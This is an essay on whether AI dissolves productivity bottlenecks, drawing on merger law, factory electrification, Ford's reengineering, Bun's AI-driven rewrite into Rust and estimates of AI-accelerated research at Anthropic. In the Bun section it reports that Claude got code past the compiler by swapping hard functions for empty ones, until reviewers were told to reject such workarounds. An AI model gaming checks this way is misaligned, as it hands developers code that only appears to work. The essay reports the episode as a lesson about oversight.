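Suppose a firm is about to make a change it can't undo, with a 4% chance of a hidden fault that would cost $1 million. Each day of waiting reveals a quarter of the remaining faults, so the first day prevents an expected loss of $10,000, the second $7,500, and so on. If a day's delay costs $3,000, the firm should wait five days. If AI finds half the faults beforehand, it should wait only two. If the firm could reverse the change cheaply, it should not wait at all.

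These numbers are a reason for short pauses before irreversible steps, but only when someone has a chance to learn something during the pause. Leaving a document in an inbox for ten days doesn't help if the people who could object don't know about it, or if nobody is willing to stop.

### A merger, an operation and an inspection

AI can value the other company in a merger and search its contracts in days instead of weeks. The board's vote takes only minutes, but the directors need time before it because they answer for the decision, have to agree on it and can rarely reverse it. In 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court found that the directors of Trans Union had been grossly negligent in approving the company's sale after a two-hour meeting with no written valuation. Today's directors could have an excellent valuation within the two hours, but they would still need time to question it. US law also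 requires the parties to most large mergers to notify the government and then wait, usually for 30 days. AI could take months out of the preparation, but it probably couldn't reduce the whole process to a weekend.

AI can shorten a surgeon's talk with a patient before an operation by explaining the risks beforehand, in the patient's own language and for as long as the patient likes. The surgeon might then need ten minutes instead of thirty, which would free five hours a week for a surgeon who sees 15 patients. But the operation won't happen any sooner if the patient is waiting six weeks for an operating room. The patient also has to decide whether to go ahead, and may want a night to think. A hospital could save more time by reducing the talk to a signature, but a frightened patient would then have no good moment to refuse.

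A safety inspection's value depends largely on the inspector's independence. AI can compare photographs of new gas pipes with the plans and flag a missing valve, but a builder who takes the photographs also chooses what they show. An overnight pressure test takes just as long if AI reads the gauge, because a slow leak needs time to appear. But a six-week wait for the inspector's visit doesn't make the pipe safer, and the city could shorten that wait by letting AI clear the simplest cases.

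## Whether substitution removes bottlenecks

A city that lets AI clear the simplest inspections doesn't make its inspectors any faster. It replaces part of their work. People who think AI will overcome bottlenecks usually expect some kind of replacement, and it can happen in four ways:

1. Someone automates the slow step.
2. The organization uses more of the fast input in its place.
3. The organization redesigns the process so that the step disappears.
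4. New organizations that never had the step take over the customers.

### Automating the slow step

Anyone who can speed up the step that holds up all the others has something valuable to sell. If AI cuts the cost of drafting a document from $80 to $8 while review still costs $20, halving the cost of review saves $10 per document, but halving the cost of drafting again saves only $4. A software company deciding what to build next therefore has good reason to switch from drafting tools to review tools. If a customer also produces five times as many documents because they are cheaper, the review tool is worth five times as much to that customer.

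This is the point behind Coey's complaint that growth models spread innovation evenly over all tasks. Coey also doubts that numbers taken from the past 40 years will hold once AI does research. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the yearly flow of new ideas is

new ideas = constant × (research spending)^λ × (existing ideas)^φ

Here λ measures how much extra spending helps, and φ how much old ideas help people find new ones. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling spending doubles the flow of ideas. If AI helped researchers choose better experiments and raised λ to 0.75, the same increase in spending would multiply the flow by 2.8. Coey thinks AI could also raise φ by making earlier work easier to find and combine, but calls the evidence so far anecdotal.

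Coey makes two more suggestions that bear on slow tasks. A model could include digital workers, whose number grows with investment in AI instead of with the population. It could also let machines make people better at the slow tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a machine either replaces the person at a task or doesn't help with it. Coey hasn't built a model with these changes and admits that suggesting them is much easier.

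Organizations can quickly shift effort to a slow step. At the software company that doubled its output, AI was soon reviewing most pull requests, though careful human reviews still took longer than before.

The best reply is that inventors have always had this incentive. Schools and theaters have been getting more expensive relative to manufactured goods for generations, and anyone who could have taught a class or staged a play with a tenth of the labor would have become rich. The historical rate of automation already includes the inventions prompted by the high cost of slow steps, so the incentive alone is no reason to expect faster automation. AI also has to make the search for inventions more successful, so Coey's doubts about λ and φ matter more than the point about where the money goes.

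### Using more of the fast input

In an online forum discussion of how much AI speeds up whole companies, one participant gave the standard argument that making the tightest bottleneck four times as wide speeds up the work only until the second tightest becomes the limit. Another partly disagreed, arguing that a company may divide its effort between two kinds of work because that division is best at current speeds. If one kind then takes almost no time, the company may need less of the other. More of the fast work might make up for some of the slow work, or the slow work might have been useful at the old speeds without being strictly necessary.

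Suppose two departments want different versions of a product. The firm can hold meetings for 15 days to choose one and then spend 40 days drafting it, which takes 55 days in total. Or it can draft both versions in 80 days and compare them in 5, which takes 85. Once AI makes drafting 20 times as fast, meeting first takes 17 days, but drafting both versions and comparing them takes 9. The firm now finishes 6.1 times as fast as it used to, although Amdahl's law gives a ceiling of 55/15, or 3.7, if the firm keeps the meetings. It exceeds that ceiling by skipping the meetings, which were worth holding only because drafting was slow.

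A large software project from May 2026 shows how far a team can replace human review with AI and automatic tests. Bun is a program for running JavaScript code, with more than 22 million downloads a month. It had 535,496 lines of code in the language Zig, and its developers kept having to fix memory errors that another language, Rust, largely prevents. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer, Bun's creator Jarred Sumner, had Anthropic's Claude translate the whole program in 11 days. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and the work cost about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

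The translation added about a million lines. To read them all within the 11 days, a person would have had to get through 3,800 lines an hour, day and night. Sumner relied on other checks:

- **Existing tests.** Bun's tests are written in a third language, so they work on either version. On one operating system, 60,624 tests made almost 1.4 million separate checks. The team skipped or deleted none of them.
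- **AI reviewers.** For each copy of Claude that wrote code, at least two others looked for faults. They saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning.
- **Better instructions.** When the same mistake kept appearing, Sumner changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. At one point Claude was getting code past the compiler by replacing difficult functions with empty ones. Sumner told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

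These checks replaced reading every line, but people still had to judge whether the checks worked. Sumner spent about three hours deciding how to translate common patterns, compared much of the old and new code side by side, and looked at whether the AI reviewers were catching real differences. Before merging, he also made sure the tests were actually running.

The tests missed some errors. Sumner lists 19 known cases in which something that used to work stopped working, all since fixed. In one, Claude left a limit in the code that a comment marked as temporary. This limit cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects reached it. A person reading the line would probably have questioned it. Still, 19 errors is few for a program of this size, and the new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one.

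Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, and so has an interest in the project looking good. Part of the account is easy to check. Sumner says Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has used the Rust version since June 17. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) looked inside a copy of Claude Code and found a Bun version number newer than any public release.

Translating an existing program is an unusually good case for replacing human review. The new program had to do what the old one already did, and developers had been building the old program and its tests since 2021. In Liang's terms, this left hardly any new decisions to specify. A team writing a new product starts without such tests, and someone has to decide what the tests should check.

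Other steps also took up a larger share of the total time once the writing was fast. Anthropic's own product began using the new version 34 days after the merge, and by July 8 the full public release had not yet happened. If writing it by hand had taken 365 days and the same 34 days had followed, AI would have made the writing 33 times as fast but the whole process up to first use only 8.9 times as fast, which is still a very large gain. Sumner also says the team would never have spent a year on the rewrite, so in practice there would have been no new version without AI.

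### Redesigning the process

Factories once had a single steam engine or water wheel that turned long steel shafts under the ceiling, with belts running down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the machines had to stand in rows along the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole building.

The first electric motor in a factory probably dates from 1883. At first, owners mostly replaced the steam engine with motors and changed nothing else. In one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. Later, factories gave each group of machines its own motor, and eventually they gave one to each machine.

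That last change made the shafts and the layout they required unnecessary. David and Wright (1999) explain in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that factories could then occupy lighter, single-story buildings, with machines placed in the order the work needed. Materials moved through the factory faster, and a firm could alter one department without shutting down the others.

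| Year | Electric motors' share of factory drive power | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| About 1900 | under 5% | 146 |
| 1919 | just over 50% | 187 |
| 1929 | nearly 80% | 322 |

Output per hour rose by 87% in the 40 years to 1919, then by 72% in the next ten. The large gains therefore began almost four decades after the first motor, and motors took 46 years to supply about four-fifths of drive power.

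In *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, Pethokoukis (2023) quotes a 1990 article in which the economist Paul David explained the delay. The old factories still worked, so replacing them didn't pay. Architects and engineers also had to learn, one kind of factory at a time, how to design for the new system. David and Wright add that electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914. They also warn against crediting electricity alone, because mass immigration from Europe ended in the same years. Industrial wages rose 50% to 70% faster than prices within a decade, and employers began to hire more carefully and keep workers longer.

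An office can change faster than a factory. In the early 1980s, Ford's accounts-payable department in North America had more than 500 employees. They compared each purchase order with the delivery record and the supplier's invoice, and paid if the three agreed. They spent most of their time on cases where the documents disagreed. Hammer (1990) recounts in *Reengineering Work* that Ford planned to cut the staff by 20% with new computers, until its managers learned that Mazda did the same work with five people. Even allowing for Mazda's smaller size, Ford's department was five times as large as it should have been.

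Ford asked its suppliers to stop sending invoices. A buyer now entered each order in a database, and a clerk at the loading dock checked arriving goods against it. If they matched an order, the clerk accepted them and the computer prepared the payment. The number of items to match fell from 14 to 3, and where Ford used the new process it needed 75% fewer people. Hammer does not say how long this took, but Ford started in the early 1980s and had the results by 1990.

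Ford's figures are about labor, but redesign can also shorten waits. Hammer mentions an insurer that took 22 days to process an application, though people worked on it for only 17 minutes. Infinitely fast AI would have shortened that process by 17 minutes. At another company, Mutual Benefit Life, up to 19 people in five departments handled each application. The company gave the whole job to one person with a computer system that supplied the expertise, and the typical time fell from 5–25 days to 2–5 days.

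Hammer wanted managers to question sign-offs in the same way, by asking whether a manager needs to sign every purchase request, only those above $500, or none. One manufacturer dropped the sign-off for small items. Departments bought them from approved suppliers with a bank card, and the company compared the charges with its accounts each month. This suits cheap items better than expensive ones, because the company finds out about a bad purchase only after paying for it.

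A redesign can also remove a safeguard that nobody had written down. Ford's new process still had one person order the goods and another accept them, so a dishonest dock clerk could not easily get the company to pay for an order that no buyer had made. A company that copied the process but let the dock clerk enter orders too would save a little more labor and make theft much easier.

Success stories also make redesign look more reliable than it is. According to the National Academies' *Corporate Reinvention in the Information Age*, a 1990s study of what the US Army could learn from business, only about 25% of large redesigns succeeded. Companies often cut staff in advance, and when the new process failed, the people who knew how to run the old one had left. The study notes that writers on redesign reuse the same few examples. Its own version of the Ford case leaves only "a few people" in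 accounts payable, whereas a 75% cut from 500 would leave about 125.

### New organizations

A low success rate for redesigns matters less to an industry than to a company. If 12 firms each have a one-in-four chance of success, three will succeed on average, and the chance that at least one does is 97%. Customers can then move to the firms that succeeded, or to new firms that never had the slow step.

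Old firms often have steps that no longer serve a purpose. Hammer describes an electronics company that spent $10 million a year managing a stock of parts worth $20 million. The procedures dated from a time when the stock was worth $200 million and cost $5 million to manage. A new competitor would have no reason to copy those procedures.

Competition can remove a bottleneck without driving the old firm out of business. Ford lost $1.5 billion in 1980 as customers switched to European and Japanese carmakers, and Mazda's five clerks showed Ford's managers what was possible. According to the National Academies study, most companies attempted radical redesign only when competitors threatened them. Starting fresh may also help firms gain more from AI. The software company that doubled its output gained much more from AI in its newer code repositories than in its older ones.

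Even so, replacement can be slow. Suppose new firms start with 1% of an industry's sales, and the ratio of their sales to the old firms' sales grows 30% a year. They will reach half the market in about 17.5 years. If the ratio doubles each year, they will take less than seven.

Some slow steps also apply to new firms as much as old ones. A new drug company has to run the same trials. Nobody can start a rival permit office, so a city's applicants have to wait for the city to change. And new firms add steps as they grow, often with good reason, such as after a theft or a lawsuit.

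### Why substitution is easier in the long run

The factory owners who kept their steam engines were acting sensibly. Suppose an old steam factory makes a product for $85 a unit, and its building has long been paid off. A new electric factory could make it for $60, but the building would add $35, for a total of $95, so keeping the old factory is cheaper. Once the old factory wears out, electricity becomes cheaper, because a new steam factory would also need a $35 building and its total would be $120. If factories last 40 years and their ages are evenly spread, a quarter of them will wear out within ten years. An economist would therefore find almost no substitution of electricity for steam in the first year, but almost complete substitution over 40 years.

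Estimates of the elasticity of substitution (σ) from short periods may be too low for forecasts of the distant future, partly because substitution takes time. A firm can buy more of the cheap input within a year, but over ten years it can also retrain staff, change contracts, move departments and design products that need less of the expensive input. Inventors also have time to respond, legislators to change rules, and new firms to grow.

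AI may also shorten the long run. Sumner writes that until very recently, a project like Bun could not realistically change its programming language. With AI, Bun did so in 11 days. Procedures that exist mainly as software and documents may also become much easier to replace. Buildings, laws and the habits of thousands of employees probably won't change nearly as fast.

### When a bottleneck dissolves

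Most of these changes widen a bottleneck without removing it. If people still do some of the work, the limit on output disappears entirely only if one of two conditions holds:

- σ between the slow steps and the fast ones rises to 1 or more.
- The set of steps that need people shrinks to nothing.

In the earlier formula for the gain from unlimited productivity, the limit on output depends on both σ and AI's share of the work. If AI does half the work and σ is 0.5, output can at most double. If σ rises to 0.9, the maximum is a 512-fold increase, and at 1 there is no limit. If σ stays at 0.5 but AI's share rises to 99%, output can grow at most 100-fold. At 99.9% the maximum is 1,000-fold, and at 100% people no longer limit output.

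Automating or abolishing steps reduces the work that needs people, and finding ways to use more of the fast input raises σ. An organization may not need to satisfy either condition fully, since most would be content with 100 times their present output.

These conditions also have limits. When σ is 1 and the two kinds of work are equally important, doubling output without adding slow work takes four times as much fast work. σ also has to stay at 1 or more even after enormous changes. Removing people from every step leaves other limits, such as energy and raw materials. The conditions concern output, not cycle time. A drug trial that follows each patient for 52 weeks takes at least 52 weeks, even if robots run the whole hospital.

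### Two percent growth and new bottlenecks

The most serious objection to all four routes is that people have been using them since the Industrial Revolution. People automated weaving, replaced messengers with telephones, rearranged factories and drove old companies out of business, yet income per person in the United States grew by only about 2% a year for 150 years.

The 1920s show how this could happen. Electric motors removed one of the largest bottlenecks in the history of manufacturing, but growth in the economy as a whole was good rather than extraordinary. Manufacturing output for a given amount of labor and capital rose by 76% over the decade, according to figures that David and Wright take from the economist John Kendrick. In the whole private economy, the increase was 22%, or about 2% a year, because many activities had gained much less from electric motors. On farms, for example,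 it was 14%.

New bottlenecks appear as old ones are removed. In the Bun project, Claude could soon write code faster than its rented computer could handle. A single slow search could freeze the disk for minutes, and the machine ran out of space and crashed several times. Fixing the program's structure then revealed about 16,000 compiler errors. But Sumner's team solved each problem within hours or days, mostly by using more AI. A new bottleneck slows an organization for long only if it's harder to remove than the old one.

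Laws and preferences can keep a person doing a step even when a substitute exists. A country may require a human judge because its citizens want a person to answer for the sentence. Parents may want a human teacher, and people may pay to watch other people play football. Cheaper AI wouldn't change these preferences, and as everything else became cheaper, people could spend more on them.

The 150-year record is strong evidence that removing bottlenecks one at a time doesn't make growth explode, but weaker evidence about a technology that might remove many at once. An electric motor could drive a lathe, but people took decades to work out how to arrange the factory around it. AI can already do some of the work of redesigning how it is used.

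### A fixed list of tasks

A blogger who predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 makes largely this argument. In July 2026, after hearing Charles Jones give a talk on AI and growth, the blogger objected that Jones assumes production needs a fixed list of tasks and expects machines to take over the remaining ones about as slowly as in the past.

On the slow rate, the blogger argues that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when researchers moved from systems that learned a single task to systems that can apply what they learn from one task to another. Earlier machines had to be designed separately for each job, which would explain why the last tasks took so long. The effect of this change is still too small to show up in Jones's data. The blogger's main evidence is that the research organization METR has measured a rapid rise in the length of tasks AI can complete, and that many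 other tests show a similar pattern.

Those tests mostly cover work on a computer, so the argument also depends on progress in robotics. The blogger believes that software is no longer the main obstacle, that robots can already learn about as well as people and mainly need more data and computing power, and that the remaining hardware problems are fairly ordinary engineering. Jones's slower simulation implies that robots will match a typical worker in the 2040s or later, rather than around 2030, and the blogger thinks this difference explains nearly all of the gap between their growth forecasts. With the earlier date, Jones's model should give similarly fast growth.

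The objection to the fixed list is that growth may not need every task on it. A task that is hard to automate is a bottleneck only for output that depends on it. Even if machines never learn to care for dementia patients or play professional sports, a company can still build more factories, robots and power stations.

This is right about factories but less so about the economy as a whole. Suppose care makes up 5% of spending and can't be automated, while everything else becomes 1,000 times as plentiful. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5, total output rises only about 20-fold, and care takes 98% of all spending. Machines would still produce 1,000 times as many goods, but people would value most of the extra goods very little compared with another hour of care. Whether that counts as slow growth depends on whether growth is measured by physical output, such as the number of power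 stations, or by how much better off people are.

A fixed list of tasks could also be wrong because it leaves out new ones. Ford's clerks no longer match invoices, and few people now oil line shafts, but checking AI-written code hardly existed as a task five years ago. If new tasks like this keep appearing and need people at first, the list could gain tasks while machines remove others.

### Facts and forecasts

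Some of these disagreements are about facts that researchers or companies could check now. A firm can find out whether a review is necessary by skipping it for a random tenth of its low-risk changes and counting the faults that follow. Economists could extend the automation data beyond 2023 to see whether machines still take over less than 2% of the remaining tasks each year. Someone could also count how many companies that reorganized around AI got faster, since the 25% success rate is about 30 years old.

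Other disagreements depend on how general AI will become. One is whether AI that is good at writing software will also be able to rewire a house. Another is whether AI will be able to do new tasks as soon as they appear, or whether people will have to do them for years first, as they did after earlier inventions. The long record of 2% growth is a poor guide to the future if AI can do new tasks from the start, but probably a good one if automating each task takes a separate effort. In the second case, Coey's inventors will be needed for a long time.

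Neither better data nor more capable AI can settle whether a society should keep human judges. The robot forecast should be much easier to check. If robots can't do most ordinary physical work by the early 2030s, the blogger's date was wrong, and growth of 30% by 2040 becomes much less likely. If they can, Jones's slower simulation will have been wrong about the 2030s, even if a few tasks still need people a century from now.

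## AI laboratories as a test case

The companies that build AI models are probably the best place to look for bottlenecks. Their staff use AI more heavily than almost anyone else, often months before the public can, and at least one of these companies, Anthropic, publishes figures on the effects. The companies also have slow inputs. Computing power is scarce, an experiment that trains a model for ten days takes ten days no matter how quickly someone wrote the code, and people still decide which experiments to run.

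An AI laboratory can check much of its work automatically and needs few outside approvals, so a hospital with the same tools should expect smaller gains. If slow steps hold AI laboratories back, they should hold back most other organizations even more. But if the laboratories speed up a lot, it doesn't follow that other organizations will too.

### Code, surveys and tasks

Anthropic's most quoted figure is the number of lines of code each engineer merges per day. According to the company's *When AI builds itself*, this number stayed level from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it.

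| Period | Code merged per engineer per day (2024 = 1) |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.5 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | over 45 |

The first two figures appear in a July 2026 note by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR. The last is from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public.

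Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The warning applies even more to the third quarter, when code per engineer rose more than fivefold, because it's hard to believe that engineers became five times as productive in three months.

Some of the new code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic probably wouldn't have paid someone for four years to make those fixes, so they were worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

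In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as they would have with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a METR experiment in early 2025, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In a later survey of AI use (METR 2026), METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they remembered that experiment. METR also reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and concluded that it provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and how its questions were framed.

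Experiments have also become less reliable, though their bias is in the opposite direction. In its follow-up to the 2025 experiment, METR (2026) found that developers tended not to submit the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, so the measured speedup was probably too low.

Anthropic's third figure is the share of its research and development that Claude leads, one of the measures it proposed in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

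By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

The 26% is a share of tasks and does not directly measure a speedup. If it were a share of working time, and AI cut the human time on those tasks to zero without helping anywhere else, the staff would work 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be higher, because AI also helps with the other tasks, or lower, because supervising AI takes time. The 26% may also be inaccurate, because Claude did the rating and may misjudge how much of the work was its own.

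Anthropic also reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, as it did at the software company where each reviewer's load doubled. Claude now checks every proposed change, and Anthropic calculates that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. The company also reports that staff come up with far more ideas, tools and projects than it can pursue.

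### What a fourfold gain would mean

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an April 2026 article by the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that AI is very unlikely to have helped Anthropic as much as having everyone work four times as fast would have, though the obvious reading of the staff poll is that it did.

The article's main measure is serial labor acceleration, which is how many times as fast staff would have to do everything, including meetings, thinking and writing, to match the benefit of AI without using it. A fourfold acceleration would mean that each employee did four hours of work in every hour, which is worth much more than having four times as many employees.

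Serial labor acceleration also differs from how many times longer last week's work would have taken without AI. Suppose an engineer spends 20 hours a week on coding and 20 on everything else. AI makes coding seven times as fast, and the engineer keeps the same hours. Without AI, the week's code would have taken 140 hours and all the week's work 160, so the engineer could truthfully answer "four times" in a survey. But the other half of the job has not changed, so with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5 between the two halves, the week's work is worth only 1.75 times as much as before, and the serial labor acceleration is 1.75.

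Anthropic's poll asked about the kinds of projects people would have been working on anyway. That wording excludes entirely new projects, but not extra code within the old ones.

Redwood's other argument is that a true fourfold acceleration would have had effects that Anthropic said it wasn't seeing. It estimates the speed of research on AI methods as

research speed = (serial labor acceleration)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

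where both inputs are multiples of their old level. If computing power stays the same, a fourfold acceleration makes research about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better methods and one-third to larger training runs, so AI progress as a whole would be about 1.75 times as fast.

Anthropic, however, had said that overall progress would not double until AI helped its staff roughly ten times as much as it already did. Ten times a fourfold gain is a 40-fold gain. In Redwood's formula, a serial labor acceleration of 5.3 is enough to double progress, and an acceleration of 40 would make progress more than five times as fast. So either Anthropic had a very different model of research, or its fourfold gain was not serial labor acceleration.

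Redwood's own guess was about 1.55, which by the same formula makes AI progress only 18% faster. The article stresses that this guess is rough, and the formula is uncertain too. Redwood considers exponents on labor from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible, and over that range a fourfold acceleration would make overall progress 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast.

### From lines of code to research output

Kwa tried to estimate the same quantity, called researcher uplift in the note, from the eightfold rise in code instead of from what staff said. The estimate assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding.

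In the simplest version, code rises eightfold and everything else a researcher produces stays the same. Research output is then 2.8 times as high if σ is 1, 1.8 times as high if σ is 0.5, and unchanged if σ is 0.

Kwa's main point is that researchers chose to produce that much code. If other work were a severe bottleneck, someone whose coding became very fast would spend the saved hours on that work instead of writing eight times as much code. At σ = 0, people who use their time well could at most double their code, because even if coding took no time, they could only double the hours they spend on everything else.

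Under that assumption, the numbers obey

rise in code = (coding speedup)^σ × (researcher uplift)^(1 − σ)

The table compares the simple version with Kwa's results.

| σ | Output if other work stays the same | Output if researchers reallocate their time | Coding speedup this requires | Share of time now spent coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 114 | 3.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.75 | 23 | 17% |
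| 1 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 83% |

With σ at 0.5, researchers now spend 83% of their time on other work instead of 50%, so they do about 1.7 times as much of it. That raises the gain from 1.8 to 2.75. With σ at 2, researchers have moved time toward coding, so a much smaller coding speedup explains the same amount of code. Estimated output is close to 2.8 in both cases.

Kwa also uses the table to rule out very low values of σ. If σ were 0.3, AI would have to make coding 114 times as fast, and Anthropic's researchers would have to spend only 3.5% of their time on it, which Kwa finds implausible. This suggests that σ is at least 0.5. The inference relies on one number, but there are few other figures from which to estimate σ between tasks inside a single company.

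The uplift estimates agree across values of σ partly by luck. Kwa shows that they agree most closely when code rises by a factor of about 7.4 (e²), which is very near the eightfold rise. They no longer agree at the third quarter's 45-fold rise, which implies an uplift of 3.7 at σ = 0.5, 6.7 at σ = 1 and 12 at σ = 2 if the securities filing counts code in the same way. The 45-fold rise therefore gives a less precise estimate of how much faster people work than the eightfold rise did.

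### Objections to Kwa's estimate

AI may use more lines of code to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 experiment, ten developers did some tasks with AI and others without it, and they added 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they could use it. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise by the middle figure, 1.83, reduces it to 4.4-fold. Kwa notes that AI already wrote most of the code when output was 2.5 times its old level, so longer code probably explains little of the rise from 2.5 to 8.

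A lot of the code may also be barely useful. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to build a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another, and to redo a whole statistical analysis for a single sanity check. Nobody would have done either by hand. Even within useful work, AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than the code that matters most. When Kwa allows for that difference, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. It falls further, to between 1.8 and 2.1, if AI also writes 1.83 times as many lines.

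The most damaging objection is to the assumption that people use their time well. Someone who believes that σ is low can accept all of Kwa's algebra and conclude that Anthropic's staff write too much code, perhaps because coding with AI is fun and merged code is easy to see and count. Kwa infers weak bottlenecks by assuming that staff choose sensibly, but the eightfold figure is consistent with strong bottlenecks and poor choices too. Some of the code may also improve products that customers pay for, which is a sensible use of time but doesn't speed up research.

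However, Kwa assumes that AI helps only with coding. If AI also made the rest of the work 1.3 times as fast, the estimate at σ = 1 would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, but others at METR disagree. One colleague objected that if AI's code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has little value, real code output rose only about 2.5-fold. The simple version at σ = 1 would then give an uplift of 1.6, almost exactly Redwood's guess.

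### How fast the models improve

A company doesn't necessarily progress faster when its researchers work faster, because they may still have to wait for computing power to run experiments. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines the company's results. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

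Their main measure is an index that combines many tests of AI models into a single score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the results:

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025 (March 2024 to October 2025 = 1) |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
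| Range across other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 |

METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate is lower when all developers are included, which METR says may be because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than its competitors do. Anthropic's models also now get close to full marks on many of the tests, which makes further progress harder to measure.

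The result covers well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as a correct answer. METR considers the link to broader usefulness uncertain. The estimate also depends on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone could show a single jump, with the same rate of progress before and after.

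METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025. A new training method could be one of them. Epoch AI examined four measures of AI progress and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Those models arrived during METR's baseline period, so they can't easily explain a further speedup after it, but a later advance in training could have had a similar effect.

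Anthropic's pace roughly doubled while people were still doing essential work there and AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. This is evidence that an organization can speed up a lot before AI takes over every step.

Outsiders can't check the best evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers move faster. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but METR could not publish the details of the bottlenecks.

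METR took no payment from Anthropic but got free use of its models. It disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticizes redactions.

There is some reason to think the redactions hide a stronger case rather than a weaker one. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of that report put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In a separate document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR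 judged that Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

### Bottlenecks or bad measures?

The figures get smaller as they get closer to what the company is trying to achieve:

| Measure | Date | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer | Third quarter of 2026 | over 45 |
| Code merged per engineer | Second quarter of 2026 | 8 |
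| Staff members' estimates of their own output | March 2026 | about 4 |
| Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift | Second quarter of 2026 | about 2.5 |
| Redwood's guess at the same quantity | April 2026 | about 1.55 |
| METR's estimate of the pace of model improvement | October 2026 | about 2 |

The baselines differ. The code figures are relative to 2024, and the staff estimates are relative to having no AI. METR's baseline runs to October 2025, when Claude was already writing much of the code, so METR's figure leaves out any speedup AI had brought by then.

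A rough calculation for the second quarter suggests how much of the gap comes from bottlenecks. Code output rose eightfold, but if AI uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job, the real increase was 4.4-fold. If coding was half of the work and σ is 1, each researcher's output rose 2.1-fold. By Redwood's formula, with no extra computing power for experiments, research then goes 1.5 times as fast. If a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which AI assistance doesn't speed up, overall progress is 1.33 times as fast.

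So the pace of progress rises only a sixth as much as the amount of code. A factor of 1.8 arises because the amount of code is a poor measure of progress, and a factor of 3.3 because other work and computing power did not increase along with the code. If half of the code was also useless, the poor measure would account for a factor of 3.7 and the bottlenecks for only 1.9. The inputs are guesses, but only very extreme ones would eliminate either cause.

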